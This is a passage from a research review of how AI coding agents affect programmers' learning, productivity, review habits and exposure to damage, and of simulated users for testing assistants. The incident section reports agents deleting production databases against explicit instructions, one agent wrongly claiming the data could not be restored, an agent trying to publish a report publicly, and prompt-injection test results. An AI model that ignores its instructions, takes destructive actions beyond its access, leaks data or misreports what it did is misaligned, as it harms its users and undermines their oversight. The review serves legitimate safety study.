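Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, directly tested whether AI assistance gets in the way of learning. They did the research at Anthropic, where Shen was a visiting fellow. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

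The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about 15 percentage points or three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The score gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails.

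Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted them into six styles.

| Style of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
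| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of people who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Still, the number of messages looks like a poor measure of risk. People who repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code sent between five and 15 queries and learned the least, while someone who has AI write everything may need only a couple.

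Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. Even experienced programmers are beginners with a library they have never used, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. But only four participants had been coding for less than four years.

A pilot with 20 people found a larger gap in the same direction. In two earlier pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. They may just have wanted to finish a paid task quickly, but this shows how hard it is to keep a comparison group from using AI.

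Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) came close to a replication in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, though they tested how well people understood their own code rather than a new library. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with an AI chat assistant and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked people to find them without help.

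| | Written by hand | Produced with AI | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

AI saved about ten minutes of programming but added half a minute of searching and somewhat raised the chance of missing an error. That is worthwhile for a program that someone will use once, but a team that maintains the code for years may face the extra searching and risk with every repair. The programs were very short, and some participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger ones. People did not always notice the gap, since 18 of the 33 who rated their understanding gave the same rating to the program they had written and the one they had produced with AI.

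Coding agents leave users even less code to write. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code, and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot, most of the agent users' advantage disappeared. Agent users who pasted in ready-made prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code less.

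During the first task, the agent users sent an average of 5.8 prompts and the chatbot users sent 11.6. Measuring heavy use by number of messages would therefore have classified the students who delegated most of the work as the lighter users.

Some experiments have not found a loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues describe a study of 21 people in which understanding was about the same with and without AI. In another study, of 15 people, GitHub's Copilot assistant improved performance but not understanding, and people who checked its work often understood more. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

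### Skill not gained and skill lost

The experiments with Trio, Java and the web game tested people shortly after they had done the work. They show that people can finish a task without learning much from it, but they do not show that programmers lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use capture how people apply their existing skills far better than whether they are forming new ones. It does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

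*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after test, though it used logic puzzles rather than code. People solved puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. They may also have been struggling more than the others, and losing some practice at puzzles isn't the same as losing a skill built up over a career.

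A programmer's output may not reveal any of this. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao argues that a programmer who uses AI to replace practice can produce the same work as one who uses it to support practice, but only the second gains skill. The data fit the idea that the two kinds of use can be distinguished in supervised contests without AI, but they cannot establish what caused the difference.

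An employer could measure lost skill by giving programmers a short debugging exercise to do without AI before they get a coding agent, and a similar one every few months afterwards. Programmers still waiting for the agent would again be the comparison group, because scores can also change with practice or boredom.

### Misjudging how much AI helps

Programmers can also over-trust an assistant by believing that it saves time when it doesn't. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a METR trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

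Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their projects very well. The misjudgment may be the more lasting result, because a programmer who wrongly believes that an assistant saves her time has little reason to change how she uses it.

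METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said that working the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers found it hard to report their time because they did other work while an agent ran. As a result, the experiment probably leaves out the most active AI users,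 whose results would be most useful for understanding heavy use.

Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were wrong about how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Survey results are much more favourable than those of either experiment. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of 57 respondents at one technology company felt more productive with AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from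 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, reported the smallest increases in value. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. Heavier users may really benefit more, or people who believe in large gains may use AI more. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of the tools' value, partly because employers rather than employees receive most of the benefit. But it does suggest that many technical workers feel they need AI, whatever its measured effect on their speed.

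### Supervising several agents

Many keen users already run several agents at once. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 99 developers mentioned using more than one, often to work on tasks in parallel. Suppose a programmer has three agents that each finish a change every 20 minutes, and a careful review takes her ten minutes. In an eight-hour day, the agents produce 72 changes, which need 12 hours of review. She can work a 12-hour day, leave a third of the changes until the next day, or cut each review to less than seven minutes. Overwork and over-trust are therefore closely connected, since she can work fewer hours by checking the changes less carefully, or check them all carefully by working longer.

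Data from companies fit this picture. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated code, cites figures on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than output had. These trends don't come from an experiment, so other changes at the companies may have contributed. Review times could also have grown because people were reading more carefully or because changes were waiting longer for a reviewer.

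Evidence is mixed on whether developers check less over time. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. In mid-2025, projects accepted more than half of agent-written pull requests without human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent to make it. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

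Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented on fewer over time. Both trends could be real, since a team may start to require a review for every change while its reviewers become less thorough. A recorded approval does not show how carefully the reviewer read the code.

The evidence on fatigue is less direct. In the 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, some practitioners worry that spending the day reviewing code instead of writing it will lead to disengagement and burnout. These worries are a reason to study fatigue, but they aren't measurements of it. Huang and colleagues, however, found a few developers who said that agents made their work less stressful. The multiple-choice answers in the survey of 119 practitioners are a reason to study compulsive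 use as well, but we can't tell from them whether people are using the tools compulsively or just have a lot of work.

Researchers could measure fatigue more directly by recording each programmer's hours, sleep and number of active agents, and planting harmless errors in the changes she reviews. If she missed more errors late in the day or with more agents running, that would be evidence of overload. To look for compulsive use, they could ask programmers each afternoon when they planned to stop, then check whether they started new agent tasks after that time. Researchers would also have to record who assigned the work, to rule out deadlines as the explanation.

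### Whether expertise protects

Experienced developers keep a good deal of control over their agents. In a survey by Huang and colleagues, respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time, and 65 of the 99 said their own expertise was important for using agents well. The researchers also observed 13 developers. Two of them had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once, and five tested their code more systematically when they used agents.

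This is encouraging, but the people studied were likely to be careful. Huang and colleagues recruited their survey respondents from projects related to AI and studied only people with at least three years of professional experience. The developers they observed were thinking aloud in front of researchers for 45 minutes, and may check less when they work alone.

Skill seems to help people understand code that AI has written. In the web game experiment, students who knew more about web programming understood their own code better, whether they had used the agent or the chatbot. In the Java experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of self-rated programming ability went with 37% less time per planted error. However, each extra year of professional experience went with about 5% more time.

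But expertise did not protect people from every risk. People who used AI learned less about Trio even if they had coded for years, and METR's developers misjudged their own speed despite five years on a project. In the survey of 119 practitioners, senior professionals were less likely than others to turn to AI before documentation or colleagues, but they reported the most use of AI to cope with stress.

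Expertise therefore seems to protect programmers mainly from accepting bad code in a field they know well. They are still at risk in unfamiliar work, such as the tasks on which three of Huang and colleagues' developers let the agent lead, because they may be able to judge whether the program runs but not whether the code is sound. They can also misjudge how much time they are saving. Expertise takes practice to build. With the agent, novices in the web game experiment submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less, so a manager who looked only at finished work could not tell which students were ready to supervise an agent alone.

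### Comparing heavy with light users

Most of these studies compare work with and without AI, or one kind of AI tool with another. Only METR's survey and the study by Oertel and colleagues compare people by how much they normally use AI.

| Study | Main comparison | Evidence about amount of use |
|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Handwritten, AI-produced and unfamiliar code | No significant link between usual AI use and speed at finding errors |
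| METR's survey | Workers who use AI more or less | Heavier users report larger gains, without measurements to confirm them |
| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | People who did or didn't ask for help with puzzles | Covers use during the experiment, not usual use |
| Shen and Tamkin | AI or no AI | None |
| Balepur and colleagues | Coding agent or restricted chatbot | None |
| Becker and colleagues | Tasks with or without AI | None |
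| METR's second experiment | Tasks with or without AI | None, and the heaviest users are probably missing |
| de Souza Santos and colleagues | Levels of professional experience | None |
| Huang and colleagues | None | Describes experienced agent users only |

The result from Oertel and colleagues is very uncertain. They had people rate their use of AI for coding on a five-point scale that combined frequency with experience. Each extra point was associated with 6% more time per planted error, but the confidence interval ran from about 8% less to 23% more. The analysis also pooled all three kinds of code, so it did not test whether frequent users had particular trouble with AI-generated code. People who relied heavily on the assistant during the experiment and engaged little with the task did understand significantly less, but that finding concerns how they approached one task, and a light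 user could approach it the same way.

For a better comparison, researchers could give heavy and light users of similar programming ability the same set of agent-written changes, with some trivial and some dangerous errors planted. If the heavy users missed more of the dangerous errors, long use might have made them less careful, or careless people might be more drawn to agents. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing people before they start using an agent and again six months later.

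A persona test that grades only the assistant's replies would miss most of these harms, even if the persona were a programmer with an agent open all day. Even a correct, well-written change that is safe for a user who reads it can be risky for one who has stopped reading. To measure over-trust, a test has to include errors that a careful user would catch and record whether the user catches them.

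## Assessing damage from coding agents with access to real systems

A programmer who skims her agent's code may release a bug. The agent can also do damage that never shows up in the code, because it works on her computer with her files, saved passwords and permissions. The retired teacher, who uses only a chat window, faces little of this risk.

### From instruction to executed command

Suppose the programmer works for an online shop that has a production system, which serves real customers, and a staging system, a copy where programmers test changes. The staging system has stopped connecting to its database, and she asks her agent to fix it.

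| Step | What happens | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | She types "fix the database connection in staging" | Add that the agent must not delete anything |
| Plan | The agent proposes to replace the faulty database with a new one | Ask whether the old one holds anything worth keeping |
| Search | The agent reads her files and finds an access token, a string of characters that works like a password | Notice that the token also opens production |
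| Approval | The agent requests permission to run a deletion command | Check which database the command would delete |
| Execution | The command runs, perhaps within a second | Very little |
| Report | The agent writes that it has fixed the connection | Check that the shop still works, and restore a backup if it doesn't |

Asking users to approve each command can be a weaker safeguard than it looks when a command identifies a database only by a long string of letters and numbers. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the change in words. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

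The best protection is to limit the agent's access before it starts. If she or her employer had given the agent a token that worked only on staging, the shop's customers would have noticed nothing, even if she had missed every later warning.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

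The experienced users in this comparison were also very heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. People who use a tool that much presumably like it, and some of the more cautious newcomers may have stopped using it, so the rise in automatic approval could be partly a selection effect. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and some people may have taken a while to change the setting.

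Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

### What people give up when they stop approving each action

Manual approval seems to have stopped few dangerous commands, so replacing it with automatic approval may not be a serious loss. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. They aren't necessarily careless, since someone who read every request would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe.

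An experiment with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced an ordinary command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with its own product, auto mode, which automatically checks each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so both checks together would have blocked 943.

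Results from real use point in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. These results are harder to interpret, however, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

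The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users watch the agent. In the study by Huang and colleagues, two of the developers who let the agent lead still refused some of the software packages it tried to install, which is also some evidence of this.

But Anthropic reported the two trends separately, so the people who interrupt may not be the same people who approve everything automatically. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), and neither reason has much to do with dangerous commands.

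Watching an agent helps only with mistakes that take time. A programmer can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong files, but a deletion may finish before she has read the command. Experienced users therefore probably lose little protection when they stop approving each action, because they had little to begin with. Commands that take effect at once are dangerous whether or not users approve each action.

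In August 2026, after the February figures were collected, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Sessions without manual approval now often have an automated check, so the older figures on automatic approval are a poor guide to how many actions go unchecked by either a person or software today.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

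Developers who read an agent's code carefully may still approve its commands with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They recruited 124 mainly through LinkedIn and 79 through Prolific, a paid research website. Half the respondents used agents every day.

The survey asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or changing production settings. 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the figure ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Among the 105 people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily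 be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a sizable benefit from reviewing code carefully.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, less often approved four of the more dangerous types of action without close review. They may be more careful in general, or seeing the changes may help them notice what the agent is about to do.

Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving six of the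 seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

People who gave agents more independence did not make up for it with other safeguards, and only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. An employer trying to find out how many actions go unreviewed would therefore often have no record to check. The survey relies on people's own estimates and its sample doesn't represent developers in general, so we can't use the 64% as a rate for all programmers. The survey still gives a reason to test approval separately from code review.

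### Incidents of data loss and outage

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with the agent. Fortune (2025) describes him as a software engineer, but TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* describes him as a venture capital investor, and SaaStr's account says the project was an attempt to build an app without a developer. Lemkin was clearly a heavy technical user, but probably not a professional programmer.

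The agent had direct access to the live database because Replit used a single database for both testing and real data. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, 11 times in capital letters, but it deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the records, but he recovered them himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company separated testing databases from live ones. The Stack was more skeptical of Lemkin's story, noting that he had not published his exact prompts and that "production" overstated what it considered a pet project.

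The second case did more damage to people who had never used the agent. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment when its credentials failed to match, and it deleted a storage volume in an apparent attempt to fix the problem.

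PocketOS lost new customer signups and three months of reservations, and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway, which hosted the database, later restored the data from a backup. Crane founded a software company and uses AI every day, but the news report doesn't say whether he is a programmer.

Crane complained that Railway had let the deletion through without confirmation, while Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" using a token with full permissions. Railway concedes part of Crane's point in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users of its website had 48 hours to undo a deletion, but programs that sent the same command directly had no grace period. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct commands. It also admits that its process for creating tokens made it too easy to grant more access than the work required.

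After the deletion, Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. An explanation like this is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible one whether or not it describes the real cause. The command log and the token's permissions are more reliable.

Professional engineers can have similar trouble. GeekWire summarizes a Financial Times report of a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had deleted and recreated part of a system. Amazon blamed a user's error in setting access controls, which it said could have happened with any tool. It said the incident affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and denied that a second outage reported by the newspaper had affected its cloud business.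 Both accounts of the December incident could be true, since an error in access controls can allow an agent to do damage that it otherwise couldn't.

All three cases involved access to a live system. Like the reports of delusions, they can't show whether experts or novices are at higher risk, because nobody has counted how many of each give agents this kind of access.

### Leaked secrets and insecure code

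An agent can leak information while trying to complete an ordinary task. When uploading a report to one of Anthropic's internal drives failed, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. An outsider can also cause a leak by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. This can happen even when the user has asked only for a summary of the page.

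Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks, ten times each, in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex coding agent with an automated reviewer, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. The test used the same custom browser connection for both companies' models and left out the safeguards in their own browser extensions. OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. So a user's exposure can depend a great deal on the product, even if her habits stay the same.

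Insecure code can cause harm much later, when an attacker finds the flaw. People also write insecure code without AI, so researchers need a comparison group to measure how much AI adds to this risk. In an earlier experiment cited by Wu and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. Current agents may do better than that assistant because they can run tests on their own work.

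The 2026 survey of 203 developers suggests that many flaws would be hard to catch, although it did not measure flaws. Of the respondents, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Even so, 39% gave agents a high degree of independence in security and compliance work.

A fair comparison would give programmers of similar skill the same tasks, with and without an agent, and have reviewers look for flaws without knowing who had used one. Researchers should report flaws per task as well as per line. If an agent made half as many flaws per thousand lines but wrote three times as much code, the finished program would still contain 50% more flaws. Comparing AI-written code in hobby projects with human-written code at banks would mostly measure differences between hobbyists and banks.

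### Calculating exposure

The risk from an agent's actions depends on how many it takes, how many of them nobody reviews, how often an action is harmful and how much the harm costs. Multiplying these four numbers gives an expected loss:

Expected yearly loss = actions per year × share unreviewed × chance that an action is harmful × cost of the harm

This counts risk per action, because neither a rate per conversation nor a rate per user shows how much an agent did.

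Only the number of actions has a good basis in published data. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found about four turns in a typical Claude Code session. Each prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If the programmer is an expert who runs ten sessions a day for 250 days a year, her agent takes 120,000 actions a year (10 × 250 × 4 × 12). The biologist who wants help with a chart is a novice and runs 25 sessions a year with the same agent, which takes 500 actions (25 × 4 × 5). The session counts are invented, as are the example's other inputs that don't come from the paper.

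| | Programmer | Biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 120,000 | 500 |
| Share unreviewed | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that an action is harmful | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Cost of one harmful action | $50,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss per year | $4,800 | $0.05 |

The programmer takes 240 times as many actions as the biologist, leaves four times as large a share of them unreviewed and would lose 100 times as much from a mistake, so her expected loss is 96,000 times the biologist's. The biologist might give vaguer instructions and so run a higher risk per action, but even if that risk were ten times the programmer's, the programmer's expected loss would still be 9,600 times the biologist's.

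The calculation assumes that people catch every harmful action they review, but in the experiment with planted commands, people caught 13.6% and auto mode caught 89%. The next table uses those catch rates and keeps the programmer's other numbers the same.

| How the programmer works | Harmful actions that get through | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| She reviews 20% of actions and approves the rest automatically | 97% | About $5,840 |
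| She reviews every action | 86% | About $5,180 |
| Auto mode checks every action | 11% | $660 |
| She reviews 20% of actions, but the agent can't reach customer data, so a mistake costs $500 | 97% | About $58 |

Reviewing all 480 of the agent's daily actions would take much of her day and reduce the expected loss by only about 11%. Keeping the agent away from customer data would reduce it by 99%, even if she kept approving most actions automatically. A programmer working in her own codebase may catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, and auto mode may do worse on harmful actions that are less obvious than the planted ones. But review would have to be extremely good to reduce the loss as much as limiting the agent's access would.

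The programmer could also save her attention for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API, the service that other companies' software uses to run Claude, were irreversible. If the same share held for her agent, about four of its 480 daily actions would be irreversible, few enough for her to read properly. But the software would have to recognize those actions reliably, and Railway's system handled the command that deleted PocketOS's database like any other request.

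An expected loss of about $5,840 a year can also be misleading about a typical year. With these numbers, the programmer has about an 89% chance of a year without damage, but each damaging mistake costs $50,000. An employer who tried the agent with five such programmers for three months would have an 86% chance of seeing no damage. A company with 100 of them should expect about 12 incidents a year.

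The chance that an action is harmful is the hardest number to estimate, because serious accidents are rare. Blocked actions and near misses are more common, so they provide more data. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one blocked action. Someone would have to read a sample of these blocked actions to find out how many would have caused damage.

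An assessment of damage should include disruption as well as permanent loss. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, but Crane's customers still had 30 hours of disruption. An employer could estimate how long such disruption would last by deleting a copy of a database and timing how long its staff take to restore it.

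## Building simulated users who resemble real ones

A tester can safely delete a copy of a database, but can't ethically keep a man awake for three nights while a sycophantic chatbot praises his ideas about physics. A persona test avoids hurting anyone by having one model play the man and another answer him. The test reveals more when the simulated user closely resembles the people it is meant to protect.

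### How a persona test runs

Besides the persona, the tester gives the user simulator a task and the facts this user would know. The simulated user and the assistant then take turns until the user ends the conversation or it reaches a set limit. A judge, usually a third model, scores the conversation against written criteria.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users with assigned personas to test 20 models on 806 tasks in six areas, including coding, health and travel. The assistant isn't shown the persona, so it must infer the user's needs from the messages. The simulator has no access to the correct answers or scoring criteria. In five of the six areas, all the personas for a task start from the same opening question and first reply, which makes it easier to attribute later differences to the user. The benchmark also includes a neutral user without a persona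 for comparison, and separately checks whether the simulator stuck to its persona.

The choice of persona can affect what a test finds. Suppose a tester wants to know how an assistant treats a man with a new theory of gravity, and starts with a generic persona, "a software developer who is interested in physics". The simulated user opens with "Hello! I've been working on a simple model of gravity and would appreciate your feedback." The assistant points out that the model conflicts with the measured orbit of Mercury. The user thanks it for the clear explanation and says goodbye.

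In a more detailed persona, the man might be between jobs and have worked on the theory with the assistant from ten at night until four in the morning for three weeks. He writes short messages in lowercase and pastes in program output without comment. He treats every objection as a bug to fix, has shown the theory to nobody else and mentions his sleep only if asked. He opens with "v14 fits the galaxy data now, write it up as a paper". When the assistant mentions Mercury, he answers "ok add a term for that". Six versions later, he asks for a letter turning down a job interview, because the paper matters more.

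The first conversation tests whether the assistant knows some physics. An assistant could pass that test and still fail the second, which checks whether it keeps refining a worthless theory because each request looks like an ordinary technical task.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Mehri, Laban and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (May 2026). They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They gave each of 24 simulators a summary of what the real user had wanted, and the simulator held a new conversation with the same goal.

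A language model then described how each real or simulated user had behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Software sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behavior. A perfect simulator's conversations would fall into the clusters in the same proportions as the real ones. The researchers measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions are identical and increases as they become more different.

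| Compared with the real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (the largest gap) | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulator for coding was almost nine times as far from the real users as another group of real users was. A simple classifier correctly told real from simulated behavior at least 90.9% of the time for every simulator. To check the clusters, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, and asked them to pick the odd one out, which they did correctly 86.7% of the time.

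Part of the gap may arise because the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a newer model, Qwen3.5, and people may write differently to different assistants. But that would explain little about which behaviors were missing. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played a user with a coding task, it reproduced requests for alternatives and rejections of proposed solutions fairly well. It rarely wrote terse, businesslike messages or blunt orders, and it added greetings, gratitude and enthusiasm that real users seldom showed. Heavy technical users are likely to write in the terse, blunt style that Gemini rarely reproduced.

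Simulated customers have the same faults. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the simulator's place in 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight, with the same AI agent. They then gave each of 31 simulators a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched these people in conversational behavior, the agent's success rate and ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

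The simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas a person might have complained. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulators also rated the agent generously, and GPT-5.1's overall scores were too high by 18% of the rating scale.

### Whose experience simulators misjudge

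A simulator that is accurate for the average user can still be inaccurate for particular groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria 18 online shopping tasks to attempt with an AI agent. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those where the agent always failed with simulated users to those where it always succeeded, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design.

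The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. A company that relied on the simulated average would not have known that its agent served one group of customers much worse than the other.

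The errors also varied with difficulty. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with American users. Some of the first gap is probably luck, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do a little better on the next attempts, whoever the user is. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the second gap, but each difficulty level had only three tasks.

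The choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between tests of two versions of an agent might mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

People in both customer service studies were also acting, since the researchers paid them to follow written instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of those people may have been confused in the way real customers are, while others may have skimmed their instructions. The comparison with WildChat avoids this problem because WildChat users had their own reasons for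 asking.

### Why simulated users are too tidy

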